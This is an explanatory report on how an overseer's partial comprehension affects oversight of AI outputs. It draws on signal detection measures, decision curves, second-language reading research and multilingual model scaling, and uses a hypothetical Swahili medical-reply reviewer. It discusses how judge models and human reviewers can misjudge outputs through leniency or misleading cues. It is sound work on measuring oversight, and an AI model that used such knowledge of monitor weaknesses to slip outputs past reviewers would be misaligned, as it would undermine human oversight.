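# How the quality of oversight depends on how much the overseer understands

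## What partial comprehension is and how oversight quality is measured

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system often means reading what the system wrote and deciding what to do with it. An overseer is a person or model whose verdicts determine whether the output is released, rewarded in training or returned for correction. Many overseers have partial comprehension, meaning they understand some but not all of a text because of its language, subject or difficulty. It is not obvious whether an overseer's usefulness declines gradually as comprehension falls, or stays mostly intact for a while and then disappears suddenly.

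PROMPTS, a service run by the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers by text message. MIT Solve's *PROMPTS* profile reports more than 15,000 questions a day, with AI answering the common ones and nurses taking those that carry more risk. Hamilton, in *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, gives the AI's share as about 70%. Now suppose (this part is invented, and Jacaranda may work quite differently) that a reviewer with decent but incomplete Swahili checks each AI reply before it goes out. A woman late in pregnancy has asked about a painkiller that she ought to avoid. A safe reply contains the words *usinywe dawa hii*, "do not take this medicine", and a dangerous one contains *unywe dawa hii*, "take this medicine". The two differ only in the syllable *-si-* inside the verb. A reviewer who recognises the verb stem and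 every other word in the message, but never learned the negative form, would by most counts seem to know nearly all of the text and still be unable to tell the two replies apart.

How much a reviewer understands is separate from how well they judge. Comprehension is how much of the content the reviewer has grasped. The easiest measure to take is lexical coverage, the percentage of running words in a text that the reviewer knows, but it is only a proxy. Questions about the content test comprehension more directly. Discrimination is the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, regardless of where the pass threshold is set. Oversight quality is how much the reviewer's verdicts improve decisions compared with deciding without them. It is measured against verified labels, which are judgments of good and bad that someone competent has checked.

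How much an overseer understands does not always predict how well it oversees. A doctor may follow every word of a reply and not know the maximum dose of the drug. A reviewer who follows very little may still do passably if the bad replies happen to be the short or garbled ones. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalise this worry for AI judges. In their account, a sound judge keeps its verdict when only length or format changes and alters it when the substance changes, and high agreement with a set of labels does not show that it does either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns oversight of AI research, treats oversight as both a state (understanding) and an act (exercising control), and notes that an organisation able to oversee may not do so because of cost or negligence.

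### Hits, false alarms and leniency

The standard tools for measuring discrimination come from signal detection theory, which engineers devised to describe how well an observer can tell a real signal from noise. Psychologists later applied it to many kinds of human decisions. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* (Huang and Ferreira, 2020) uses it to study people deciding whether sentences are acceptable, which is close to a reviewer's job. The paper's toy numbers can be used unchanged for a reviewer who sees 25 good replies and 25 bad ones.

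| | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer passes it | 20 (hits) | 10 (false alarms) |
| Reviewer holds it back | 5 (misses) | 15 (correct rejections) |

The hit rate H is the share of good replies that the reviewer passes, 20/25 = 0.8. The false-alarm rate F is the share of bad replies that the reviewer passes, 10/25 = 0.4. Discrimination is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) = 0. Here z(0.8) = 0.842 and z(0.4) = −0.253, which gives d′ = 1.095. A reviewer who passes good and bad replies at the same rate has a d′ of 0, and that is what guessing looks like.

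Leniency is how readily an overseer passes an output, good or bad. The usual measure is the criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], and in the example it comes to −0.294. A negative c means a lean towards "yes". Compare a stricter colleague who passes 15 of the 25 good replies and 5 of the 25 bad ones. The colleague's rates are 0.6 and 0.2, d′ is again 1.095, and c is +0.294. Both reviewers get 35 of 50 verdicts right. They are equally good at telling the replies apart, and one of them sends out twice as many bad ones. (Some studies count catching an error as the hit. That reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ alone, so it is worth checking which convention a study uses before comparing figures.)

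The formula can fail on a small test. If the reviewer passes all 25 good replies, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. *Diagnostics and Training of Affordance Perception in Healthy Young Adults* sets out a common correction, which replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases of that type. With 25 good replies, a perfect hit rate counts as 0.98.

If the overseer gives scores instead of a plain yes or no, the tester can move the pass line and work out H and F at each position. Plotting H against F gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A guesser's curve runs along the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and better discrimination bows the curve away from it. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Cacioli (2026) notes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that AUC requires no assumption about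 how the evidence is distributed, whereas d′ in its simple form assumes two bell curves of equal width. AUC does not show where the pass line sits, so two models with the same AUC can have very different criteria and need different repairs. A model that cannot discriminate needs better training, while one with a badly placed pass line only needs the line moved.

### Judge models, pairs and kappa

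Much of the evidence on partial comprehension concerns machine overseers. A judge model is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade or compare outputs (also called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model). A reward model is trained to give an output a single numerical score, and developers often use those scores to train another model or filter its outputs. A judge is defined by more than its underlying model. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge configuration as the model checkpoint together with its chat template, grading rubric, decoding settings, the parser that extracts the verdict and the software that serves the model. Changing any of these creates a different judge, which may have a different passing threshold.

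A judge can score one answer at a time (pointwise) or choose between two (pairwise). When the judge has no reference answer (a known correct answer to compare against), pointwise scoring is harder than pairwise scoring because, as *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) observes, context easily sways the score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the better output higher, and guessing gives 50%. Testers must decide how to count ties; Usami and colleagues count them as misses.

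Pairwise accuracy is closely related to AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Under the bell-curve assumption, the reviewer with a d′ of 1.095 would have an AUC of about 0.78. This reviewer is right on 70% of pass-or-hold verdicts but would be right on about 78% of pairs, so comparing one study's pass/fail accuracy with another's pairwise accuracy is misleading unless the difference is taken into account. Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure leniency. If a judge adds two points to every answer in Swahili, it ranks the Swahili answers exactly as before but passes many more of them.

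Many studies report kappa instead, a measure of agreement between raters corrected for the agreement expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives Cohen's formula as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance. In the table above the reviewer agrees with the verified labels on 35 of 50 replies, so Po = 0.70. The reviewer passes 60% of replies and half of all replies are good, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce.

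Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the rater. Real traffic is not evenly split between good and bad replies. Suppose the same reviewer, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, judges 1,000 replies of which 50 are bad. The reviewer passes 760 good replies and 20 bad ones, and holds back 190 good and 30 bad. Raw agreement rises to 0.79, because most replies are good and the reviewer passes most of those, but kappa drops to about 0.15. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its validation results for this reason, since its label sets are deliberately lopsided. A fall in kappa from one language to another may therefore reflect a different share of bad answers rather than a difference in how well the judge understood them.

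### When a verdict is worth having

None of these measures settles whether the overseer is useful, because none of them includes the costs of mistakes or the alternative of having no overseer. Medicine has a well-developed method for this. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare a diagnostic test with two policies that need no test at all, treating everyone and treating no one. Their measure is

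net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

where sensitivity is the share of sick patients the test catches, specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, and w is the harm of one unnecessary treatment as a fraction of the harm of one missed case.

For the reviewer, "treating" a reply means holding it back, and the "disease" is a bad reply. In the stream of 1,000, the reviewer holds back 30 of the 50 bad replies but also delays 190 good ones. If sending a bad reply does ten times the harm of delaying a good one, the 190 delays do as much harm as sending 19 bad replies, so the reviewer's net benefit is equivalent to stopping 11 bad replies. If the ratio is only five to one, the delays do as much harm as sending 38 bad replies, and the service would do better to send everything unchecked. If the ratio is above 38, holding back every reply is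 better than using this reviewer. The reviewer is therefore worth using only at ratios from roughly 6 to 38.

An overseer can therefore be clearly better than chance and still do harm. In another example, from Vickers and colleagues, dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves AUC unchanged, but a patient whose real risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines the biopsy.

If the ten-to-one ratio and the reviewer's criterion stay fixed while d′ falls gradually from 1.095, the bell-curve arithmetic puts net benefit at zero when d′ reaches about 0.64. At that point the reviewer would still pick the better of two replies about 68% of the time. Below it, the service is better off with no reviewer, even though discrimination has crossed no obvious threshold. A more suitable criterion could recover some of the benefit, provided that someone knows it needs to change.

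### Four shapes the decline could take

Plot oversight quality against comprehension and the line presumably rises overall. What people disagree about, often without saying so, is its shape.

The simplest possible relationship between comprehension and oversight quality is a straight line, where each equal loss of comprehension lowers oversight quality by the same amount. That would happen if each error were confined to a single word and errors were spread evenly through the replies, so that a reviewer who understood 80% of the words caught 80% of the errors.

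An S-shaped curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. It is flat near full comprehension because context makes up for a few unknown words, and flat near zero because recognising a few words doesn't help. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a version of this curve made of straight lines, with general capability instead of comprehension on the horizontal axis. Skill at oversight stays at a minimum while the overseer cannot do the task, then rises, and levels off when further capability no longer helps.

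On a cliff, oversight quality holds steady as comprehension falls, then collapses within a very narrow range. The painkiller message is a cliff because the reviewer cannot judge it before learning the negative form and can judge it afterwards. If a thousand messages each have a cliff at a different level of Swahili, their average is a smooth slope, even though verdicts on any one message do not degrade gently. A pass mark can also make a slope look like a cliff.

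The last candidate is below-chance performance, where the overseer passes bad outputs more often than good ones, d′ and kappa are negative, and AUC is under 0.5. This requires a misleading cue, because a reviewer who understands nothing can only guess, which gives performance at chance. For example, a reviewer might pass replies made up of familiar words and hold back the rest. If the careful replies are full of unfamiliar clinical terms, the reviewer will hold them back and pass the careless ones.

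Comparing fluent overseers with weak ones is not enough to tell these shapes apart, since all four curves can pass through any two points where the fluent overseer does better. The tester needs to measure comprehension separately from the verdicts, at many levels, spaced closely where oversight quality seems to drop. It helps to vary comprehension for the same overseer on the same texts, for instance by masking words, because two languages or two groups of people also differ in many other ways. The verified labels must cover good outputs as well as bad ones so that the tester can track H and F separately. Otherwise, growing leniency looks the same as a declining ability to tell good outputs from bad. Usami and colleagues make this point about judge prompts. A stricter prompt may reduce false preferences by moving the threshold, by making the judge worse at detecting the difference, or both,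 and results from two prompts are not enough to determine which.

Small samples give imprecise estimates of oversight quality. A reviewer who passes 10 of 25 bad replies has a measured false-alarm rate of 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. That range is wide enough to hide a sharp drop in oversight quality or suggest one that isn't there. With 400 bad replies, the margin shrinks to about five points either way. A below-chance AUC of 0.47 on a small test probably reflects guessing, and only a confidence interval entirely below 0.5 is good evidence that the verdicts mislead.

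## How second-language readers lose comprehension as unknown words increase

Researchers on second-language reading have spent more than thirty years measuring how comprehension changes with lexical coverage, the percentage of a text's running words that the reader knows. The two best-known thresholds for adequate comprehension are 95% and 98%. Webb calculates in *Research Investigating Lexical Coverage and Lexical Profiling* that these correspond to about 20 and eight unknown words on a 400-word page. Most of the measurements behind these thresholds show comprehension declining gradually as coverage falls, rather than dropping sharply at either one.

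### Where 95% and 98% came from

In the late 1980s Batia Laufer worked with teachers who believed that learners could understand a text if they knew 80% of its words. Laufer (2021) recalls in *Lexical Thresholds and Alleged Threats to Validity* that this belief came from the cloze test, in which readers can restore a text after the tester deletes every fifth word. Laufer doubted the comparison because the words a learner doesn't know are content words and tend to cluster. In a 1989 study, Laufer asked learners to underline the unknown words in an academic text, used a translation test to catch those who claimed to know words they didn't, and then tested their comprehension. Learners who scored 55% counted as "readers", since that happened to be the pass mark for English at Laufer's university. When learners knew 95% of the words, readers significantly outnumbered non-readers. Some learners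 passed at every level of coverage, so reaching the threshold only made comprehension more likely.

Hu and Nation (2000) took a 673-word story and replaced its rarer words with invented ones, making versions at 80%, 90%, 95% and 100% coverage. Because no reader could know the invented words, the researchers could set coverage instead of estimating it. Sixty-six students on a pre-university course in New Zealand each read one version. They answered 14 multiple-choice questions, then wrote down what they remembered in response to cues, in a recall test scored out of 124. Hu and Nation defined "adequate" comprehension as 12 on the first test and 70 on the second. Laufer and Ravenhorst-Kalovski (2010), in *Lexical threshold revisited*, explain that Hu and Nation chose these marks because most students who read the unaltered story reached them.

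No student reached the marks at 80% coverage, 3 of 16 did at 90%, and 35–41% did at 95%. *The Percentage of Words Known in a Text and Reading Comprehension* (Schmitt, Jiang and Grabe, 2011) reprints the averages, which are less dramatic. At the four levels, multiple-choice scores averaged 6.06, 9.50, 10.18 and 12.24, and recall scores averaged 24.60, 51.31, 61.00 and 77.17.

The 98% coverage figure came from a regression, a line fitted to the scores, and no one in the experiment read the story at that level. A straight line through the four averages reaches the recall pass mark at a little under 98% coverage and the multiple-choice pass mark at a little under 100%. If the multiple-choice pass mark had been 10 instead of 12, the same line would have reached it at about 93% coverage.

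Students in the experiment may also have known fewer of the words in their texts than labels such as "95%" suggest. The method works only if students know all the real words that remain, but Stoeckel, Nicklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A replication of Hu and Nation's (2002) coverage-comprehension study* that Hu and Nation accepted scores of just 83% and 61% on tests of the second and third thousand most common words.

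Laufer and Ravenhorst-Kalovski estimated the vocabulary of 745 students in Israel, calculated how much of a typical university entrance test that vocabulary would cover, and compared the result with the students' reading scores on the test. They proposed a minimal threshold of 95% coverage and an optimal one of 98%. The optimal threshold corresponds to a score of 134 out of 150, which exempted students from English classes, and the minimal one to a score of 116, which meant one more semester. Only ten students were in the exempt group. The optimal threshold would have been different if the authorities had set the exemption at another score, and Laufer and Ravenhorst-Kalovski say that "adequate" comprehension has no clear definition.

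The steepness of the slope in their data also depends on the horizontal axis. Scores climb fairly evenly with vocabulary size, but rise sharply towards the end when plotted against coverage. They counted vocabulary in word families, each a base word with its inflections and common derivatives. Students who knew about 2,000 families scored 7 points higher than those who knew about 1,000, and had 9 points more coverage. Between 4,000 and 5,000 families, the score rose by 11 points but coverage rose by barely 1, because each further thousand families is rarer than the last.

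### Looking for a jump

Schmitt and colleagues wanted to know the shape of the whole curve relating comprehension to the percentage of words known, and considered a straight line, a jump and an S-curve. The answer mattered for language teaching because the older 95% figure implied that learners needed 3,000–5,000 word families, whereas 98% implied 8,000–9,000.

The study's 661 readers came from eight countries and had 12 first languages. They ticked the words they knew on a list of 120 from two texts, one about climate change and one about an experiment on exercise in mice. The list also contained 30 made-up words, and the researchers dropped anyone who ticked more than three of those. The remaining readers then read both texts and answered 30 questions about each. Average comprehension was 50.5% when readers knew 90% of the words in a text, 60.5% at 95%, 68.3% at 98% and 75.3% at 100%, a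 rise of about two and a half points for each additional 1% of words known. Apart from a slight dip at 93%, comprehension rose steadily, with no obvious jump.

Tan, Stoeckel and Nicklin (2025), in *Is there a Coverage Threshold for Reading Comprehension?*, reanalyzed the same data using two methods designed to find a jump in comprehension, and found no support for a threshold. The first method, regression discontinuity, fits a trend on each side of a suspected threshold and checks whether the two trends meet. The second compared several possible patterns, such as one level of comprehension below 95% coverage and a higher one above it.

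Readers varied widely around these averages. At a typical level of coverage, about a third of readers scored more than 15 percentage points above or below the average. The best score at each coverage level from 90% to 94% was between 24 and 28 out of 30, while one reader who knew all the words scored 7. Forty native speakers also took the test, and even those who knew all the words averaged only 78.2%.

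The study has little data on readers with weaker vocabularies. It includes only 21 readings at 90% coverage, compared with 187 at 100%, and too few below 90% remained after the data checks to analyse. Below that level, the main evidence is Hu and Nation's group at 80%, who got 20% of the recall points and answered 43% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 25% expected from guessing. Comprehension could still collapse somewhere below 90%, even though the relationship is a straight line above that point.

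The 98% figure had become "an almost uncontested 'law'" of vocabulary research, according to *Unknown vocabulary density, reading comprehension, and the 98% coverage figure*, the conference abstract for a replication of Hu and Nation's experiment. Kremmel, Indrarathne and colleagues published the results in *Unknown Vocabulary Density and Reading Comprehension* (2023). They tested 104 Sri Lankan adults outside universities, added a version at 98% coverage and a second, expository text, and could not fully replicate the original. Only two differences between versions of the story were significant. Readers did better at 90% than at 80% on the multiple-choice questions, and at 100% than at 98% on the short-answer questions. On the expository text, readers at 98% did better than readers at 95%, and their advantage over readers at 100% was close to significant. It would be strange if removing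 the last unknown words made a text harder, but an odd result like this is not surprising with around 20 people per version.

### How a pass mark makes a cliff

Another replication provides the clearest evidence on where the apparent thresholds come from. In *Lexical Coverage and Reading Comprehension Revisited*, Webb, Pellicer-Sánchez and Wang (2025) gave Hu and Nation's story to 94 postgraduates at a British university, 80 of whom spoke Chinese as their first language. They randomly assigned each reader to one of four versions. Readers answered the original 14 multiple-choice questions without looking back at the story. The researchers then applied three pass marks from earlier research to the same answers.

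| Coverage | Readers | Mean score | Reached 55% | Reached 70% | Reached 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 9.73 (70%) | 19 (86%) | 13 (59%) | 5 (23%) |
| 95% | 22 | 10.32 (74%) | 21 (95%) | 18 (82%) | 6 (27%) |
| 98% | 28 | 11.43 (82%) | 25 (89%) | 23 (82%) | 17 (61%) |
| 100% | 22 | 12.64 (90%) | 21 (95%) | 21 (95%) | 20 (91%) |

As coverage increases from 95% to 100%, the mean score rises by 2.3 questions out of 14, and the share of readers who reach the 85% mark grows from 27% to 91%.

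The 85% pass mark on this test means 12 right answers out of 14. A typical reader at 95% coverage got 10 or 11 and failed, while a typical reader at 100% got 12 or 13 and passed, so one or two more right answers were enough for most of the group to pass. If scores at each of the four coverage levels followed a bell curve with the group's actual mean and spread, about 25%, 26%, 49% and 76% of readers would pass, even though the mean never rises by more than 1.3 questions from one level to the next. The actual shares rise even faster, probably because scores bunch near the maximum.

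Where the pass rate drops most sharply depends on the pass mark. With a mark of 55%, nearly everyone passes at every coverage level. With a mark of 70%, the share who pass changes most between 90% and 95% coverage. The readers and their answers are the same in all three columns. This largely explains why Laufer, who used a 55% mark, arrived at a lower threshold than Hu and Nation, who required about 85% on their multiple-choice test.

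A column that falls steeply can still be the right one to look at. If a job goes wrong whenever the reader misses more than two of 14 points, an employer needs to know the share of readers who get at least 12. But a steep fall in that share doesn't show that anyone's understanding has collapsed, because a reader can drop out of it by getting 11 answers right instead of 12.

In this study, readers at 100% coverage scored significantly higher than readers at 90% and at 95%. The differences among the 90%, 95% and 98% groups were not significant, and neither was the difference between 98% and 100%. The lack of significant differences is only weak evidence that comprehension is flat from 90% to 98%. Webb and colleagues used a strict significance level because they were making six comparisons, and with groups of this size they could reliably detect only differences of about two questions or more.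 The 90% and 98% groups were 1.7 questions apart. The pass rates are also imprecise. The true share of readers who would reach the 85% mark could plausibly be from 13% to 48% at 95% coverage, and from 42% to 76% at 98%.

Among the 72 readers below full coverage, coverage explained only 11% of the variation in scores, hardly more than the readers' own ratings of the text's difficulty (8%). The figure is low partly because the range of coverage is narrow. With the 100% group included, a comparable measure of effect size is about 0.3. In Hu and Nation's data, which go down to 80% coverage, coverage explained 49% of the variation in multiple-choice scores and 62% in recall. So coverage matters a lot across a wide range, but when readers are within a few points of each other, their other differences matter more. Webb and colleagues mention grammar, background knowledge, working memory and first-language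 reading ability. If one reader knows 98% of the words in a text and another knows 95%, that difference is therefore a poor predictor of which will understand it better.

Comprehension may rise faster as coverage approaches 100%, whereas an S-curve would flatten there. In the data from Webb and colleagues, mean comprehension rises by 0.8 percentage points per point of coverage between 90% and 95%, by 2.6 between 95% and 98%, and by 4.3 between 98% and 100%. Schmitt and colleagues' averages also rise faster between 98% and 100% (3.5 per point) than between 90% and 98% (2.2). The first few unknown words may therefore reduce comprehension the most. Laufer and Ravenhorst-Kalovski suggest one possible reason: rare words are sometimes the key words of a text. The samples are too small to be confident about this pattern.

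### Whether reading skill carries over from the first language

The word "threshold" came to vocabulary research from an older debate about whether a good reader remains a good reader in a new language. Laufer took it from Alderson (1984), who suggested that learners must know a certain amount of the second language before they can transfer reading strategies from the first. Such strategies include guessing words from context, following the structure of an argument and separating main points from side issues. Clarke (1980) called the failure to transfer them a "short circuit", in which weak language knowledge interferes with reading performance.

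Alderson asked whether reading in a foreign language was "a reading problem or a language problem". Laufer (1992), in *How Much Lexis is Necessary for Reading Comprehension?*, lists the four explanations Alderson gave for poor second-language reading. The reader may also read badly in the first language, may not know enough of the second, may use the wrong strategies for it, or may have good strategies but know too little of the language to use them. The last is the linguistic threshold hypothesis. In 2010, Laufer and Ravenhorst-Kalovski wrote that most researchers accepted some version of it. They cited Clarke, as well as Bernhardt and Kamil (1995), who had tried to combine it with the idea that reading ability is shared between languages.

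The straight line that Schmitt and colleagues found is compatible with this hypothesis, which concerns the gap between skilled and unskilled first-language readers and predicts little about the average. If the hypothesis is right, skilled and unskilled readers with equal knowledge of English do equally badly while their English is weak, and the skilled readers pull ahead only after their English reaches some level. The average of the two groups could still rise smoothly. Neither Schmitt and colleagues nor Webb and colleagues measured first-language reading, so their data can't settle the question.

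The main alternative is the compensation view, which Bernhardt developed in later work. On this view, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, with no minimum level to reach first. A skilled reader who knows few of the words still does better than an unskilled reader who knows the same few. The readers who scored 24 or more out of 30 with 90–94% coverage fit this view well, since something other than vocabulary must have helped them.

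An experiment Laufer published in 2020 shows how compensation might work. Readers had to guess the meanings of unknown words in Hu and Nation's story as they read. According to Webb, they guessed correctly 52% of the time at 90% coverage, and about 80% of the time at 95% and 98%. Comprehension was almost identical in the three groups, at 81%, 82% and 81%. A reader who knew 90% of the words could understand about 95% of them by guessing.

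Readers who knew fewer of the words were also worse at guessing the rest, presumably because they had fewer known words to guess from. By rough arithmetic, readers who knew 98% of the words were left with about 0.4 unresolved words in every 100, and readers who knew 90% were left with nearly five. The second group started with five times as many unknown words and ended with 13 times as many unresolved ones. If guessing keeps getting worse below 90%, comprehension could fall sharply there, creating something like a threshold, because readers could no longer guess enough of the unknown words. The experiment was small and did not test readers who knew less than 90% of the words.

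Schmitt and colleagues' two texts also allow a comparison by background knowledge, since most people know something about climate change and very little about exercising mice. At 94% coverage and from 96% upwards, readers scored 8 to 14 points higher on the climate text than on the mouse text. There was no clear difference from 90% to 93%, which might suggest that background knowledge helps only readers who already have enough vocabulary. However, only 18 readings of the climate text fall in that lower range, the advantage also disappears at 95%, and some of it may come from differences between the texts or their questions.

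The compensation view seems to better explain what happens above 90% coverage, where readers recover much of what they are missing. The threshold hypothesis could still be right below 90%.

### What comprehension tests leave out

These studies mostly tested whether readers had understood the main ideas. Hu and Nation sorted the ideas in their story by importance, wrote questions about the main ones and kept the pseudowords out of the questions. Schmitt and colleagues limited the number of questions about details because these would have tested knowledge of individual words, which they had already measured separately.

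Readers get many clues to a text's main ideas. In Hu and Nation's story, a caller warns Mrs Scott that a dangerous madman called George Hitchcock has escaped from a hospital and intends to kill her. Hitchcock turns out to be the head of the hospital. In the 90% version, "shoreng" replaces "joke", but a reader can still work out that someone has played a trick on her. Schmitt and colleagues rely on such redundancy to justify counting all words equally. They argue that a central word usually comes up several times and that readers figure it out.

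An error may come with no such help, because it can depend on a single word that appears once and has little to do with the rest of the text. For example, Mrs Scott makes sure that the windows are shut, and the 90% version replaces "shut" with "garnage". If the writer had written "open" by mistake, a reader who didn't know that word could miss the error and still get full marks, because none of the 14 questions is about the windows.

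Coverage measures can also miss the small parts of a language that reverse a meaning. Schmitt and colleagues assumed that their readers knew all the function words, such as "not" and "of", which made up 40% of one text and 46% of the other. That assumption is reasonable for fairly advanced learners of English. In the Swahili painkiller example, though, a count by word families would treat the whole verb as known, including the negative, because the reviewer knew its stem. Laufer and Ravenhorst-Kalovski knew of no research that had tried to find a threshold for grammar.

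None of these experiments planted an error in a text and asked readers to find it. The readers at 90% coverage answered 70% of the questions about the story correctly, but if it had contained errors, they might have caught most of them or almost none.

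## How language models' ability falls from well-covered to rare languages

For human readers, researchers plot comprehension against the percentage of words known. For a language model, the closest equivalent is the amount of training text in the language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) estimates that English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, while Fijian and Dzongkha make up about 0.0001% each. Ability falls much less than the amount of text does, because models can use in one language what they learned mostly in another. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer.

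### How an ability learned in English reaches another language

Transfer between languages starts with the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces (tokens) from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. Languages with the same script share many tokens, such as those in names, numerals and borrowed words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers (an embedding) and passes the embeddings through the same layers for every language. During training, sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar internal representations, even when they are in different languages. Developers then train the model on a task, such as answering questions, mostly with English examples. If a Swahili question has a representation close enough to that of its English equivalent, the layers that learned to answer the English question can also answer the Swahili one.

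An early example was the 2018 model multilingual BERT. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) recounts that after training on a task in English, the model also did well in languages in which it had seen no examples of the task. This was surprising because it had not been explicitly trained to match up the languages. The word pieces that languages share, one proposed explanation, turned out not to be essential. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019), researchers took a model trained only on English, froze its inner layers and learned new embeddings for a second language. They then trained the model on a task in English and swapped in the new embeddings. It did about as well as models trained on both languages from the start.

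Current models also seem to rely on English internally. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) finds that their hidden reasoning converges on an English-centred pathway, especially for well-covered languages and problems the model solves correctly.

In *From Zero to Hero* (2020), Lauscher and colleagues found that how well a model transferred a task from English to another language depended on how distant that language was from English and how much text in it the model had seen. A few task examples in the language also helped greatly. Models have changed a great deal since then, but these are still the three main factors to plot ability against.

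### Ability against the amount of text

The most detailed evidence on the amount of text comes from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, who trained 774 models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the effective amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Effective text is the sum of the text in the language itself, text in up to three helper languages and text in all other languages, with a fitted weight on everything except the language's own text. Repeated text also counts for less. If a language has U tokens of unique text and the model trains on a larger number T, the law counts them as

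U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(T/U − 1)))/λ]

where λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. However often the model rereads the text, this can never exceed U × (1 + 1/λ).

When Longpre and colleagues counted only training text in the language itself, the scaling law explained 70% of the variation in loss among multilingual training runs held back for testing. Counting text in other languages as well raised this to 98%, which is good evidence that transfer between languages is substantial.

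They also fitted the law to models trained on a single language. The last column of the table shows roughly how much of the loss comes from having limited text. It is B/D^β, where D is all the unique text available, read once.

| Language | Unique text (tokens) | E | β | Loss from limited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Russian | 705 billion | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
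| French | 363 billion | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 1.08 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.00 | 0.26 | 1.2 |

The Swahili figures are the least reliable. An E of zero would mean that a good enough model could predict Swahili perfectly, which is impossible.

Under a power law like this, ability declines smoothly as text becomes scarcer, but most of the decline happens among languages that have little text to begin with. Each tenfold cut in text multiplies the last term by the same factor, so the loss grows slowly at first and then faster. If nine-tenths of the English text disappeared, the term would rise from 0.03 to about 0.08. The same cut in Swahili would raise it from 1.2 to about 2.2, an increase about 20 times as large.

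Adding more languages to a model also has a cost, because they compete for its capacity. Longpre and colleagues extend the law to K languages:

loss = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

Here L∞ corresponds to E, and D is the amount of text in each language. The estimate of φ is 0.11, so as languages are added, the model has to be somewhat larger to perform equally well in each. The estimate of ψ is −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own. To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

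Loss measures only prediction, but scores on grammar tests follow a similar pattern. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) introduced a test in 101 languages that pairs a correct sentence with a copy containing one wrong inflection. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, ran the test on six families of models. The table gives the average scores for the largest model in each family, before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions.

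| Text in Common Crawl (tokens) | Languages | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1–100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million–1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

Before post-training, the error rate rises from about 2% in the best-covered group of languages to 6%, 17% and 35% in the progressively rarer groups. It nearly triples at each of the first two steps and doubles at the last, roughly as a power law would predict. Within the rarest group, the standard deviation between languages is about 20 points, so the average combines languages that the models handle well with others in which they are more or less guessing. Post-training raises the error rate by three or four points in every group, which removes 7% of the best-covered group's margin over guessing and 18% of the rarest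 group's.

For translation, the relationship is closer to linear in the logarithm of the amount of text. Burkert and colleagues had 53 models translate English passages into 29 languages and back, and three judge models scored how much of the meaning survived. A language's average score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl. German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29, a fall of about 0.12 for each tenfold drop in share. A correlation across 29 languages establishes the trend but could easily hide a sharp drop in a particular language. Some languages are also far from the line. Maltese scores about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares, probably because it is an official EU language and has a lot of professionally translated text.

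### Adding a little of the target language

The power law also helps explain why a few examples in the target language could help so much in 2020, since a fixed amount of extra text reduces the loss most where there was least text before. But rare languages usually have too little text to do without transfer from other languages. Longpre and colleagues compared training a model from scratch on one language with continuing to train a multilingual model on that language. The multilingual model was better at first, and the model trained from scratch overtook it only after 144–283 billion tokens. Reaching even the lower figure in Swahili would require repeating all the Swahili text in the study's collection about 187 times.

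Chen and Jumelet put a short statement, such as "This is a sentence in German", before each test sentence, written in the language being tested. This raised the models' average accuracy before post-training from 81.9% to 84.0%, with the largest gains in rare languages. The same statement in English gave 83.6%, so most of the average gain came from naming the language.

### Where ability reaches the level of guessing

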